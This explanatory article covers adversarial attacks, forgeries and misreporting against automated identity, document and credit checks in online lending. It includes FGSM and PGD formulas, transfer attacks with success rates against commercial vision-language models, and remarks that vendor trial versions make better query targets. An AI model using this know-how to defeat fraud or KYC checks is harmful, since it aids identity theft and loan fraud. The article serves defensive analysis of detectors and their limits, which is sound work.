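# Adversarial manipulation of AI identity, document and credit checks in lending

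## The stages of an automated loan check and how applicants have deceived them

A lender that takes applications online must find out who the applicant is and whether they are likely to repay. The law requires the identity check, called a know-your-customer (KYC) check, chiefly to keep criminals from laundering money through accounts in false names. Bank staff used to do this check in person by inspecting the customer's passport. Online lenders now leave much of the identity and credit checking to software that reads documents, looks for signs of forgery, compares faces and names, and estimates the risk of default.

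A small, deliberate change to an image or a set of figures can reverse a machine-learning model's answer, even if a person would notice nothing wrong. Applicants lied to lenders long before checks were automated, and generative AI has made the supporting paperwork easier to fake. Press coverage often conflates these two problems, though a defence against one may be useless against the other.

### One application, stage by stage

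Ana Ruiz, an invented applicant, earns 2,310 euros a month after tax and wants to borrow 15,000. She fills in a form on her phone, photographs her identity card, uploads a payslip and a bank statement as PDFs, and films her face for a few seconds. Lenders order the steps differently, and many leave some out.

Document capture produces a picture of the physical card, which loses some of the card's detail. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of research on forged identity documents, lists perspective distortion, uneven light, motion blur and compression among the drawbacks of phone cameras. It adds that resizing and recompressing the picture may alter traces that would reveal tampering. Some cards hold a chip with a cryptographic signature that a picture cannot imitate, but reading the chip requires suitable hardware, and many remote checks don't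 read it. Ana's payslip and bank statement never pass through a camera.

A document reader then turns the pictures into text. Older readers use optical character recognition (OCR), which matches shapes on the page to characters. Newer ones use a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images and can answer questions such as what the net monthly pay is. For Ana's payslip, the output is a few labelled fields, including a net pay of 2,310.00. National Mortgage Professional's *Why AI-Generated Paystubs and Bank Statements Are Creating A New Mortgage Underwriting Risk* distinguishes extracting data accurately from authenticating it, since a reader can work correctly even when the figure it copies is false.

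The forgery detector checks whether the documents are authentic. It receives the same images, sometimes with the file's metadata, and returns a suspicion score, such as 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The check covers both the pixels and the arithmetic. Hours multiplied by the hourly rate should equal the gross pay, and a statement's opening balance plus its transactions should equal the closing balance. According to National Mortgage Professional, a mismatch is only a reason to review the file, since payroll corrections, banking delays and clerical errors also cause mismatches.

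The face match compares the portrait on the card with the video of Ana and returns a similarity score. It is usually accompanied by a liveness check, which estimates whether the camera is pointing at a living person or a picture of one.

Name and address matching uses only text. It compares the fields from the card with the form, the payslip and outside records such as a credit bureau's file, and returns a match, a mismatch or a degree of similarity. It has to be loose enough to accept "Ana Ruiz" for "RUIZ ORTEGA, ANA M.", which also helps a thief whose name is similar to the victim's.

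The credit-scoring model receives a row of numbers (income, existing debts, missed payments, the sum requested) and returns an estimated probability of default. Suppose it returns 4% for Ana and the lender approves anything under 6%. The model received the income figure from the document reader, not the payslip. If the document reader had returned 8,310 instead of 2,310, the model would have worked correctly but estimated the risk for someone earning 8,310 euros a month.

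A human reviewer looks at the applications that earlier stages flagged, perhaps along with a random sample of the others, and approves them, refuses them or asks for more evidence. Ana's application raised no flag, so nobody looks at it. An attacker who keeps every score on the right side of its threshold avoids review in the same way.

### Adversarial examples, forgeries and misreporting

Suppose Ana wants the lender to use an income of 8,310 euros instead of her true 2,310. She could submit an adversarial example, which is an input altered on purpose so that a model makes a mistake while a person still reads it correctly. For instance, she could change the pixels of her true payslip so slightly that a person still reads 2,310 but the document reader returns 8,310. She could instead submit a forgery, a document with false content that looks genuine, by replacing the figure in matching type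 so that both people and software read 8,310. Or she could misreport her income by typing 8,310 into the income box and hoping that nobody asks for a payslip. Misreporting covers any false figure or statement that an applicant enters, with or without a forged document to support it. Applying with another person's real details is also misreporting, because the applicant falsely claims to be that person.

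Which defence can work depends on the type of deception. Anyone who compares the adversarial payslip with the extracted text will see that they disagree. That comparison will not catch a good forgery, because the picture and text agree on the same false information, and neither will a more accurate document reader. When the applicant has sent no document, there is nothing to inspect, and the lender has to ask the employer, the bank or the tax office.

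A file can also belong to two of these categories. If a forger adds a disturbance to a forged card, computed to make the forgery detector return a low score, the card is both a forgery to the human reader and an adversarial example to the detector.

### What the attacker knows, and where the false image enters

Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its numerical weights, and can calculate which change will move the output furthest. In a black-box attack, the attacker has access only to the model's answers. If Ana's lender tells applicants only "approved" or "declined", an attacker gets one word from each application, and ten applications in a week would themselves look suspicious. A suspicion score reported to three decimal places would reveal far more per attempt. An attacker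 may also build a substitute model, attack that, and hope the same inputs fool the lender's model. If 100 altered images fool the substitute and 30 of them also fool the lender's model, the attack's transfer rate is 30%.

Attacks also differ in where they enter the check. A presentation attack shows a false document or face to a genuine camera, while an injection attack feeds false images into the software in place of the camera's output. A lender whose camera check stops 95 of 100 printed fakes cannot infer from that figure how many injected fakes it would stop. Uploaded PDF files are harder to classify because there is no camera to bypass, but Das and colleagues define injection broadly enough to include a picture edited after capture. They also include tampering with scores, logs and responses in their map of the verification process, but those attacks require breaking into or impersonating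 the lender's systems, which is beyond an ordinary applicant.

### Counting the errors

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 send forged documents. The forgery detector scores every application, and the lender flags any that score above 0.5. Ten forgeries score lower and get through, so the miss rate, the share of attacks the system accepts, is 10%. Of the 9,900 genuine applicants, 198 score above 0.5, so the false-alarm rate, the share of genuine applicants flagged, is 2%. The standards for presentation attacks call the miss rate the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and the false-alarm rate the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER).

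At these rates, reviewers receive 288 flagged files, of which 90 are forgeries and 198 come from honest applicants. More than two-thirds of the flags are wrong because honest applicants far outnumber forgers.

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. At a threshold of 0.3, for example, the detector misses only four forgeries but flags 396 genuine applicants. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate are then both 4%, and this shared value is the detector's equal error rate. It is convenient for comparing detectors, but lenders do not have to use the threshold that produces it, and a lender that fears fraud more than complaints would choose a different one.

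ROC AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect ranking. For example, suppose three forgeries score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three genuine documents score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The forgery scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

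Papers on adversarial examples more often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the wrong answer the attacker wanted. For example, 30 successes in 40 attempts is a rate of 75%. All these numbers depend on the test set. A detector can do well on the forgeries in its own benchmark and badly on new ones. Das and colleagues found that even the strongest public models missed more than 25% of synthetic cards that were new to them.

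### What courts, agencies and police have reported

The best-established case is that of Yurii Nazarenko, a Ukrainian national who pleaded guilty in New York in February 2026 to conspiracy to commit fraud in connection with identification documents. His website, OnlyFake, produced at least about 10,000 fake documents between 2021 and 2024, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*. The site offered driving licences for all fifty US states and passports for the United States and about 56 other countries. Customers could choose an image that looked like a flat scan or a photograph of a card lying on a table, and they could buy packages of up to 1,000 documents. Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. A judge later decided that the year he had already spent in jail was enough punishment, according to Law360's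 *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*.

How much OnlyFake relied on AI is unclear. Das and colleagues and much of the press describe its products as AI-generated, but the prosecutors' announcement never mentions AI. Cox (2026) interviewed Nazarenko after his release for *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* and reports that he first edited passports by hand, spending up to a week on a single good one. He then moved on to templates, built a website that filled them in automatically, and added generative AI when it became widely available. Nobody has published how many of the 10,000 documents involved generative AI. The 10,000 figure also looks like a minimum, because $1.2 million would have bought 80,000 documents at the $15 apiece that Cox reports.

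The plea establishes that Nazarenko made and sold forgeries. Prosecutors say the forgeries let buyers get around KYC checks at banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, but their announcement does not link any forgery to a particular loan.

In November 2024, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) warned financial institutions that reports of suspected deepfake media, which is realistic but fake content made with AI, had been rising since 2023. Criminals had altered genuine images of identity documents or generated new ones, and had sometimes combined them with stolen or invented personal details. They used these identities to open accounts to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds, including loan fraud. The evidence comes largely from suspicious activity reports, which contain banks' suspicions that no court has tested and omit fakes that no bank noticed.

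FinCEN's alert says that institutions often found the fakes when they re-reviewed a customer's account-opening documents, which means that the original check had missed them. The useful clues frequently came from outside the picture, such as a matching face in an online gallery of generated faces, a date of birth that did not fit the photograph, or a contradiction between two documents. The alert also describes applicants who claim repeated technical glitches to avoid a live video check, and webcam plugins that play a prepared video in place of a live one. The latter is an injection attack, though the alert does not use that term. FinCEN adds that no single red flag proves fraud.

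The Indian cases are allegations. Shukla (2026), in *How Gurugram Brothers Used AI To Scam Rs 1 Crore In Loans*, reports that police arrested two brothers on 29 September 2026 and accuse them of taking more than 70 loans since 2022, worth over 10 million rupees. That averages roughly 140,000 rupees a loan. According to the police, the brothers found other people's identity papers online and used AI editing tools to alter voter cards and PAN cards, which carry an Indian taxpayer's number. They then applied to online lenders that made no physical check. The scheme was uncovered after a Delhi resident found loans against his PAN number and a damaged credit score. Bureau of AI's *Gurugram brothers arrested for allegedly using AI editing tools*, an entry in an incident tracker, adds that investigators have identified around 50 possible victims who share the elder brother's first name. If that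 is right, the brothers probably chose them deliberately, because a shared first name leaves fewer discrepancies for name matching to find.

In Gujarat, the alleged target was the face check. NDTV's *Gemini To Meta* reports the arrest of four people whom police accuse of animating victims' photographs so that the faces blinked, and playing the results on a screen during official identity verification. This was a presentation attack, because a genuine camera filmed the screen. Its purpose was to change the phone number linked to each victim's Aadhaar, the Indian national identity number. Once the new number was linked, NDTV says, the group opened bank accounts and applied for personal loans. The OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Bypass Facial Authentication and Commit Financial Fraud* (2026), a machine-written entry, summarises a general warning from Indian authorities about such attacks.

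Frauds like these may not depend on AI. In The Pioneer's *Man held in Rs 1.6 crore loan fraud racket* (2026), Delhi police allege that a syndicate borrowed about 16 million rupees from private finance companies using the real Aadhaar and PAN details of nearly 50 people, after changing the phone numbers linked to their Aadhaar records. The report mentions no AI or altered images, and the sum is larger than in the Gurugram case.

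Many of the figures and most of the warnings come from companies that sell fraud checks. Richard Atkinson, head of fraud and identity for Australia and New Zealand at the credit bureau Experian, said that spotting false income documents by manual review was "nearing on impossible", as Tchetchenian (2026) reports in *Experian’s fraud chief says AI documents ‘near impossible’ to detect*. He may be right about how the documents look, but most of the clues that FinCEN lists come from comparison with other records, and a better image generator does not remove those. A survey by the vendor InformedIQ found that about 55% of lenders were only "slightly confident" of catching sophisticated AI-made counterfeits, according to Crowdfund Insider's *InformedIQ Survey Finds Rising Auto Finance Fraud, AI Fatigue* (2026). This measures lenders' confidence, not the share of counterfeits they miss. The same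 survey's finding that 60% of organisations rarely check whether a document has already appeared in a different application is more informative.

### Did one in five Australian borrowers fake their documents?

In October 2026, Information Age's *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* (2026) reported an Australian online poll of 1,018 people, which the research platform OurTop10 had commissioned from the panel company PureProfile. Press accounts paraphrase the question as whether respondents had used AI to create new documents, or alter existing ones, for a home loan. Eighteen per cent, about 183 people, said yes.

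The headline's smallest problem is that it rounds 18% up to one in five. A random sample of this size has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the true figure could be 20%, although an online panel is not strictly a random sample.

The word "fake" is much harder to defend, because Information Age itself reports that the findings did not distinguish borrowers who prepared truthful documents from those who falsified information. The 18% would include someone who asked a chatbot to tidy up an honest employment letter. *Nearly one in five Australians say they used AI on loan documents* (Martin, 2026) gives a breakdown that helps a little. Ten per cent named bank statements, 9% employment documents, 6% payslips or other proof of income, and 3% a competing lender's rate offer, with overlaps between the groups. There seem to be few innocent reasons to alter a bank statement, but "create or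 alter" might also cover summarising one.

Information Age calls the whole sample "borrowers", but Martin describes it as nationally representative, and many Australians have never applied for a mortgage. If only half of the respondents had applied, the rate among applicants would be 36%. The headline could therefore understate the use of AI, although it overstates the fraud.

The figures by age give further reason to doubt the published total of 18%. Among Gen Z respondents 56% said yes, and among Millennials 36%. If the sample were one-fifth Gen Z and one-quarter Millennial, those two groups alone would bring the total to 20.2%, even if every older person had said no. For the total to be 18%, the two groups together can make up at most a third to a half of the sample, depending on the mix. The figures might fit a sample of established mortgage holders, but they are hard to reconcile with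 a cross-section of adults unless the age percentages were calculated from a smaller group of respondents.

The survey shows only that 18% of an online sample reported using AI on some home-loan document, and nobody established what they used it for. The figure could be too low because people may hide a crime from a pollster, or too high because they may click carelessly through a panel questionnaire.

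Other Australian evidence shows that mortgage fraud worries the authorities, but not what part AI plays in it. Martin cites a reported estimate of about $4 billion in suspect home loans across the five biggest lenders. That sum is the value of the loans under suspicion, not a proven loss. Tchetchenian also reports that AUSTRAC, the country's financial-crime agency, analysed data from ten banks and found potentially hundreds of millions of dollars in suspect lending. AUSTRAC referred mortgage brokers, accountants and lawyers to other authorities, which points to professional help at least as much as to sophisticated software. Applicants can also misreport information without either. National Mortgage News' *Consumers fearful of fraud, but willing to exaggerate income* describes a survey by the credit-scoring company FICO in which many Americans who feared fraud were willing to bend the rules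 themselves.

### Adversarial examples in the public record

OnlyFake, the Gurugram case and most of what FinCEN describes are forgery. The Gujarat case also involved forgery, but of a face, and the Delhi syndicate allegedly misreported who was borrowing. The guilty plea, the alert and the police accounts do not describe any optimised adversarial examples, which are changes calculated against a particular model so that it errs where a person would not.

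The closest to such a claim in the trade press is PYMNTS's *Banks Are Falling for Deepfake Borrowers* (2026), which describes "algorithmically optimized consumers" that fraudsters design to satisfy underwriting models. But the components it lists are a generated driving licence, AI-written employer letters and an invented financial history. These are forgery and misreporting at scale, and they would deceive a human underwriter too.

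One explanation for the gap is that fraudsters have not needed subtler methods, because lenders that made no physical check and accounts that could be unlocked with a changed phone number were easier to exploit. The record of known frauds is also biased. The Gurugram and Delhi frauds were discovered because victims found debts in their names. An applicant who altered the pixels of his own payslip would leave no such victim, and if he kept up his repayments, the lender would have no reason to reopen the file. A lender that stores only the extracted text could not find the discrepancy. One that keeps the original images could have a different document reader or a person check a sample of them, then count the disagreements.

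## Why a change that people overlook can reverse a model's answer

The public record of loan fraud contains no optimised adversarial example, but researchers have made them in the laboratory for more than a decade. They start from an input x, such as the pixels of a payslip image, and add a change δ to get x′ = x + δ. The perturbation budget ε caps the change to each pixel, so |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i. Most image files store brightness in 256 steps, from 0 to 255, so a budget of 2/255 lets the attacker change each pixel by up to two steps. The attack succeeds if the model's answer is right for x and wrong for x′.

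No formula can check the requirement that a person still reads the image correctly, so the cap serves as a rough substitute. For example, a black speck on white paper exceeds any small cap, though most readers would overlook it.

### Adding up ten thousand small changes

A toy forgery detector receives a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. It multiplies each of the 10,000 brightness values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the products and a constant, and flags the document if the total is negative. A forged payslip's total is −0.5, so the detector flags it.

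A forger who knows the weights can brighten every pixel with a positive weight and darken every pixel with a negative weight, each by 2/255. Each change raises the score by only 0.01 × 2/255, or about 0.000078, but all 10,000 changes together raise it by 0.78. The score becomes +0.28 and the forgery passes.

If the forger does not know the weights and chooses each direction at random, about half the changes raise the score and the other half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The net change is typically √10,000 × 0.000078, or about 0.008, when the forger needed 0.5. For the same reason, random grain from a scanner barely changes this detector's score, even if it is as strong as the coordinated pattern that defeats it.

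If each of n pixels changes by ε and the weights have average size m, coordinated changes move the score by εmn and random ones by roughly εm√n. The attacker's advantage is therefore about √n, which grows with the number of pixels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made the argument about coordinated changes and tested it on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The test allowed changes of a quarter of the full brightness range, which are clearly visible, though people can still read the digits.

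The toy example does not account for pure white pixels, which cannot get any brighter. On a clean white scan, the forger would lose about half of the changes and gain only 0.39, too little to pass.

### The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent

A neural network does not have one fixed weight per pixel, but near any given image its gradient plays the same role. Training relies on a loss function L(x, y), which is large when the model's answer for x is far from the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓL(x, y) gives, for each pixel, how quickly the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the updates in training, also yields this gradient cheaply. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues keeps only the sign of each entry and spends the whole budget on every pixel:

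x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

On the toy detector, FGSM produces exactly the forger's changes. It pushes the model away from the right answer without choosing a particular wrong one. An attacker who needs a specific wrong answer t, such as an income of 8,310, would instead lower the loss for t by subtracting ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)) from the input x. These targeted attacks are harder, and most frauds on a document reader would need one.

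The gradient of a real network changes as the image changes, so one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for a correction that returns any pixel outside the budget to its limit. If a pixel began at 100 and the budget is two steps, the correction changes a value of 103 to 102.

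Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how well PGD finds the worst case by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses, so the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. That has held up fairly well, though not perfectly. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, checked figures showing that one modern classifier, a ResNet-101, keeps 46.5% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD but 42.2% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. A model's measured robustness is therefore an upper limit, which a better attack may lower.

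Models also tend to give these wrong answers with high confidence. In one of the 2014 tests on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images with an average confidence of 97.6%. A lender that sends only low-confidence readings to a human reviewer would not catch errors like these.

### Competing explanations

The arithmetic shows how small changes can add up, but researchers still disagree about why trained networks are so sensitive to patterns that mean nothing to people.

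Goodfellow and colleagues thought that near-linearity was enough to explain why small changes fool networks. Engineers build networks largely from linear pieces because those are easy to train, so the toy calculation should roughly carry over. If so, a single step along the gradient should fool a network, and it does. Random noise should rarely fool one, and training on it should give little protection. After training on images with random noise as large as the FGSM changes, a network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images.

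The strict version of this account is false, because it implies that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in one region where the network is linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the network bends more often along the FGSM direction than along a random one. Small changes can still add up, since a function can bend many times and still rise overall, but something else has to explain which directions are sensitive.

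The most influential answer is that these directions carry real information. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst change the attacker is allowed to make. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will pick up faint patterns that predict the label well but that an attacker can reverse. People will see no difference because they don't use those patterns.

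In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training image from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, so that a standard network put it in a different category. They then relabelled the image with that wrong category, so a picture that a person would see as a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures reached 63.3% accuracy on unaltered test images when the wrong categories were random, where guessing would give 10%. When each category was always replaced by the same wrong one, so that what a person can see consistently pointed to a false answer, it still reached 43.7%. The faint patterns it learned must have carried over to normal pictures. Networks trained on similar data will find similar patterns, which explains why an attack made for one network can also fool another. Ilyas and colleagues found that the types of network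 that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also the easiest to fool with such transferred attacks.

They conceded that adversarial examples could have other causes as well. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the faint patterns count as useful, arguing that truly useful patterns should also support learning good general representations of images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found a more direct limit in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They repeated the mislabelling experiment and got similar results (62.0% and 33.4%). They also attacked a network and checked how much each successful example changed the output of four copies trained from different random starting points. With a budget of 1/255, about 64% of the successful examples barely affected the copies, but with a budget of 8/255, almost all of them had a larger effect.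 So the weakest attacks mostly exploit quirks of one set of weights, while stronger ones exploit patterns that the copies share.

The two kinds of example differ in more than whether they transfer, so the distinction is not circular. When Crawford and colleagues trained a new network on examples designed not to transfer, it learned almost nothing about normal images. About 86% of these examples also went back to the correct label after random cropping, small rotations, flips and colour shifts, whereas 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept the false one. An attack built on quirks may therefore be less likely to survive being photographed than one built on shared patterns.

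Another proposed explanation is that networks rely more on surface texture than on shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures with the shape of one object and the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time, but ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, chose it only 22.1% of the time. If networks rely on texture, disturbing fine detail should mislead them, and networks trained to use shape should be harder to fool. The researchers found that shape-trained networks coped better with most distortions, including noise and altered contrast, though not with blurring. But none of these distortions was an optimised attack, so the link between reliance on texture and adversarial examples is a guess.

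The texture result now looks doubtful. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the hybrid pictures spread the texture across the background too, and that people answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines. They instead removed one cue at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without fine texture, but only 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting the picture into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffling the pieces. On the shuffled pictures, people kept 76% and the same network with modern training kept 62%, so the weakness seems to come more from the training than from the design.

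The newest explanation concerns how a network represents features internally. A layer with 500 neurons can represent thousands of features if each feature is a direction in the layer's space and the directions are allowed to overlap. Interpretability researchers call this superposition. The overlap causes interference between features. The network's reading of feature j is aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), where aⱼ is the feature's actual strength and the sum adds the strength of every other active feature i, multiplied by the overlap between its direction vᵢ and vⱼ. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. Raising each of the 50 by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to its reading, although the feature itself has not changed. Small changes add up here as they do in the toy detector, but across features inside the network instead of pixels.

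Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on small artificial networks in which they could control the overlap between features. They found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts when every feature had its own direction. When features had to share directions, PGD found almost exactly the changes that the geometry predicted. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the training data left the arrangement of features to chance, and 98% when the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

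The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. When Stevinson and colleagues reduced the last layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier to two dimensions, the overlap between categories predicted the pattern of the attacks with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions for ten categories, the correlation was only 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think superposition could be the main cause. In their toy networks, more superposition brought more vulnerability, and training against attacks reduced both. Nobody has a method for adjusting superposition in a full-sized network, so there they could test only whether training against attacks reduced it, using an indirect measure.

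Researchers often title their papers with what adversarial examples are not, which makes their explanations sound more opposed than they are. A crowded network could well store faint but useful patterns from the data in overlapping directions, and an attacker could then exploit them because the effects of small changes add up almost linearly. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) likewise argues that many patterns that look meaningless are entangled with ones people recognise. The quirks that Crawford and colleagues isolated seem to be a separate weakness, so fixing one weakness may not fix the other.

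### When the meaning changes but the answer does not

A model can also fail in the opposite way, returning the same answer after somebody alters an image so that its meaning changes for any human reader. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found this across several tasks and types of network. They attribute it partly to the usual training objective, which does not push a network to use everything relevant in the image. Once a few clues settle the category, the rest of the image can change without affecting the output.

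Defences against ordinary adversarial examples can make a model more likely to keep its answer when an image's meaning has changed. Training a model to give the same answer for every change up to a set size is right only if no change of that size alters the meaning. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained this way were more prone to this failure than undefended ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made small changes that altered an image's category according to human labellers, though the models under attack provably gave the same answer for any change of that size.

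On a payslip, a few dark strokes can turn a 3 into an 8, which may be worth thousands of euros. A cap of 2/255 on the change to each pixel would exclude those strokes, but a limit on how many pixels may change, a common alternative, might well allow them. This is a bigger problem for forgery detectors, because they often have to find small local edits. None of these studies tested payslips, but a lender buying a "robust" detector should ask which changes the detector was trained to ignore.

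### Whether small changes also sway people

The definition of an adversarial example assumes that the change does not affect people, which can mean either that they do not notice it or that it does not alter their judgement.

Whether people notice an altered image depends heavily on the kind of attack. *IAP* (2025) describes a test in which 28 people tried to pick the altered image from each pair. They spotted an older type of optimised patch 94.5% of the time and a newer type, designed to be inconspicuous, 4.2% of the time. All of them had a background in machine learning and could compare the altered image with the clean one, advantages that a reviewer of loan applications does not have.

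The evidence on human judgement is less clear. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) cites earlier work that reached the conclusion stated in its title, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Reznik and colleagues cite other experiments in which images optimised on attack-resistant networks also shifted people's choices. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that changes of up to 8/255 that fooled one unusually human-like model "not infrequently" made the picture look like something else to people too. That observation was informal and concerned tiny photographs, in which a cat and a dog may differ only in a few blurry details. Printed digits are much less ambiguous, so it would be rash to infer that a faint pattern could make a loan officer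 read 8,310 for 2,310.

Reznik and colleagues tested whether attack-resistant models classify images roughly as people do, which might be expected if the same changes can sway both. They took four such classifiers and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two of them labeled differently, for example as "lion" and "container ship". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched an individual's choice about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the other participants' majority choice matched it 85% to 87% of the time.

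The average agreement across the four classifiers had to be 50%, because on every picture exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with the person. The result therefore shows only that none of the four was clearly more human than the rest. Results from 17 other resistant models are a better test, because the pictures were not designed to mislead those models in particular. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Resistance to small changes evidently brings a model somewhat closer to human judgement, but a considerable gap remains.

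### How resistant the best classifiers are

The undefended CIFAR-10 classifier that Crawford and colleagues attacked fell from 94.1% accuracy to 3.7% at a budget of 3/255. A version hardened by adversarial training was less accurate on unaltered images, at 87.8%, but still had 83.2% accuracy at that budget and 61.6% at 8/255. Hardening let the classifier withstand larger changes, but its accuracy still fell to 14.2% at 16/255.

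ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 categories, is harder. The best of the four classifiers in the study by Reznik and colleagues is Swin-L, a 197-million-parameter network and one of the stronger public models. It classifies 79.7% of clean images correctly, but only 62.3% under AutoAttack at 4/255, where an attacker with full access to the model can change each pixel by at most four steps in 255. The other three classify between 42.2% and 60.1% correctly under the same attack.

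### Attacks without access to the model

Those are white-box results, and an ordinary applicant has no access to the lender's weights. An attacker with the weights can compute the gradient, which gives the direction to push each of thousands of pixels. Without it, the changes mostly cancel, as in the coin-tossing example. Mądry and colleagues found that their hardened CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy when the attacker had full knowledge of it and 64% when the attack was computed on a different model.

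An outsider can recover some of that knowledge through a query-based attack, submitting many slightly different images and tracking how the score changes. Changing one pixel at a time would take 10,000 queries to map the toy detector once. More efficient searches propose a batch of candidates, keep the ones that score best and build the next batch around them. Reznik and colleagues made their pictures this way, with 22 candidates in a batch and up to 500 batches, so a single search could take 11,000 evaluations. The search needed the models' probabilities but no gradients.

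At ten loan applications a week, 11,000 queries would take about 21 years. The task in that study was unusual, and other attacks need fewer queries, but the time required suggests why a lender's application form is a poor target for this method. A much better target is a software vendor whose trial version returns an exact score to anyone who registers, because the lender's limits on applications don't restrict queries to the trial version.

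In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the altered image on a substitute model and doesn't need to query the target. Success depends on how similar the two models are, as the feature and superposition accounts both predict. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), images built on one version of CLIP, a public model that links pictures to text, defeated another version of CLIP 83.52% of the time but defeated ALBEF, a model with a different design, only 32.01% of the time. If a lender's checks run on a lightly adapted public model, attackers may therefore have a close copy to practise on, even if the lender keeps its own weights secret.

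Attacks of this kind now often succeed against commercial vision-language models, which were long thought difficult to attack this way, particularly when the attacker wants one specific answer. Several older methods do fail almost completely. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested eight methods on six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One of the older methods succeeded 0.6% of the time, the best earlier one 58.9%, and their own 75.0%. The principle is to alter a photograph until several public image models represent it internally much as they represent a different photograph, in the hope that the commercial model will do the same. In August 2026 they repeated the test on five more recent models and succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, from 55.7%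 on GPT-5.6-Luna to 81.2% on Gemini-3.7-Flash.

These rates are high for attacks on models whose weights are secret, but two details of the test limit what they mean for a lender. The budget was 16/255, four times the one in the ImageNet results above, and the models only had to describe a photograph in 25 words or fewer. Jia and colleagues counted a success when another model rated the descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture at least 0.5 for similarity. Two descriptions can reach that score by naming roughly the same subject. Making a model describe a dog as a boat is a different task from making it misread one digit of Ana's net pay while it reads the text around it correctly.

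## Altered images that make document readers report the wrong text

Document readers have two main designs, and the design partly determines how hard it is to make a reader return 8,310 when Ana's true payslip shows 2,310.

### OCR pipelines and vision-language models

The older design works in stages. Layout analysis finds the blocks of text on the page and cuts them into lines. The software scales each line to a standard size, and a recognition network turns it into characters. A second model, which may be a general language model or one trained on forms, receives the characters and usually the coordinates of a box around each word or line. It identifies, for example, which number is the net pay. Nguyen Tien and Le (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, say that this design still dominates in practice because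 it is traceable. An auditor can use the box to find where on the page a figure came from.

The newer design uses a vision-language model to answer questions directly from an image of the page. The model divides the image into small squares and converts them into lists of numbers called visual tokens. It then combines the tokens with the question and writes the answer. It doesn't have to transcribe the page first, so there may be no transcript to check.

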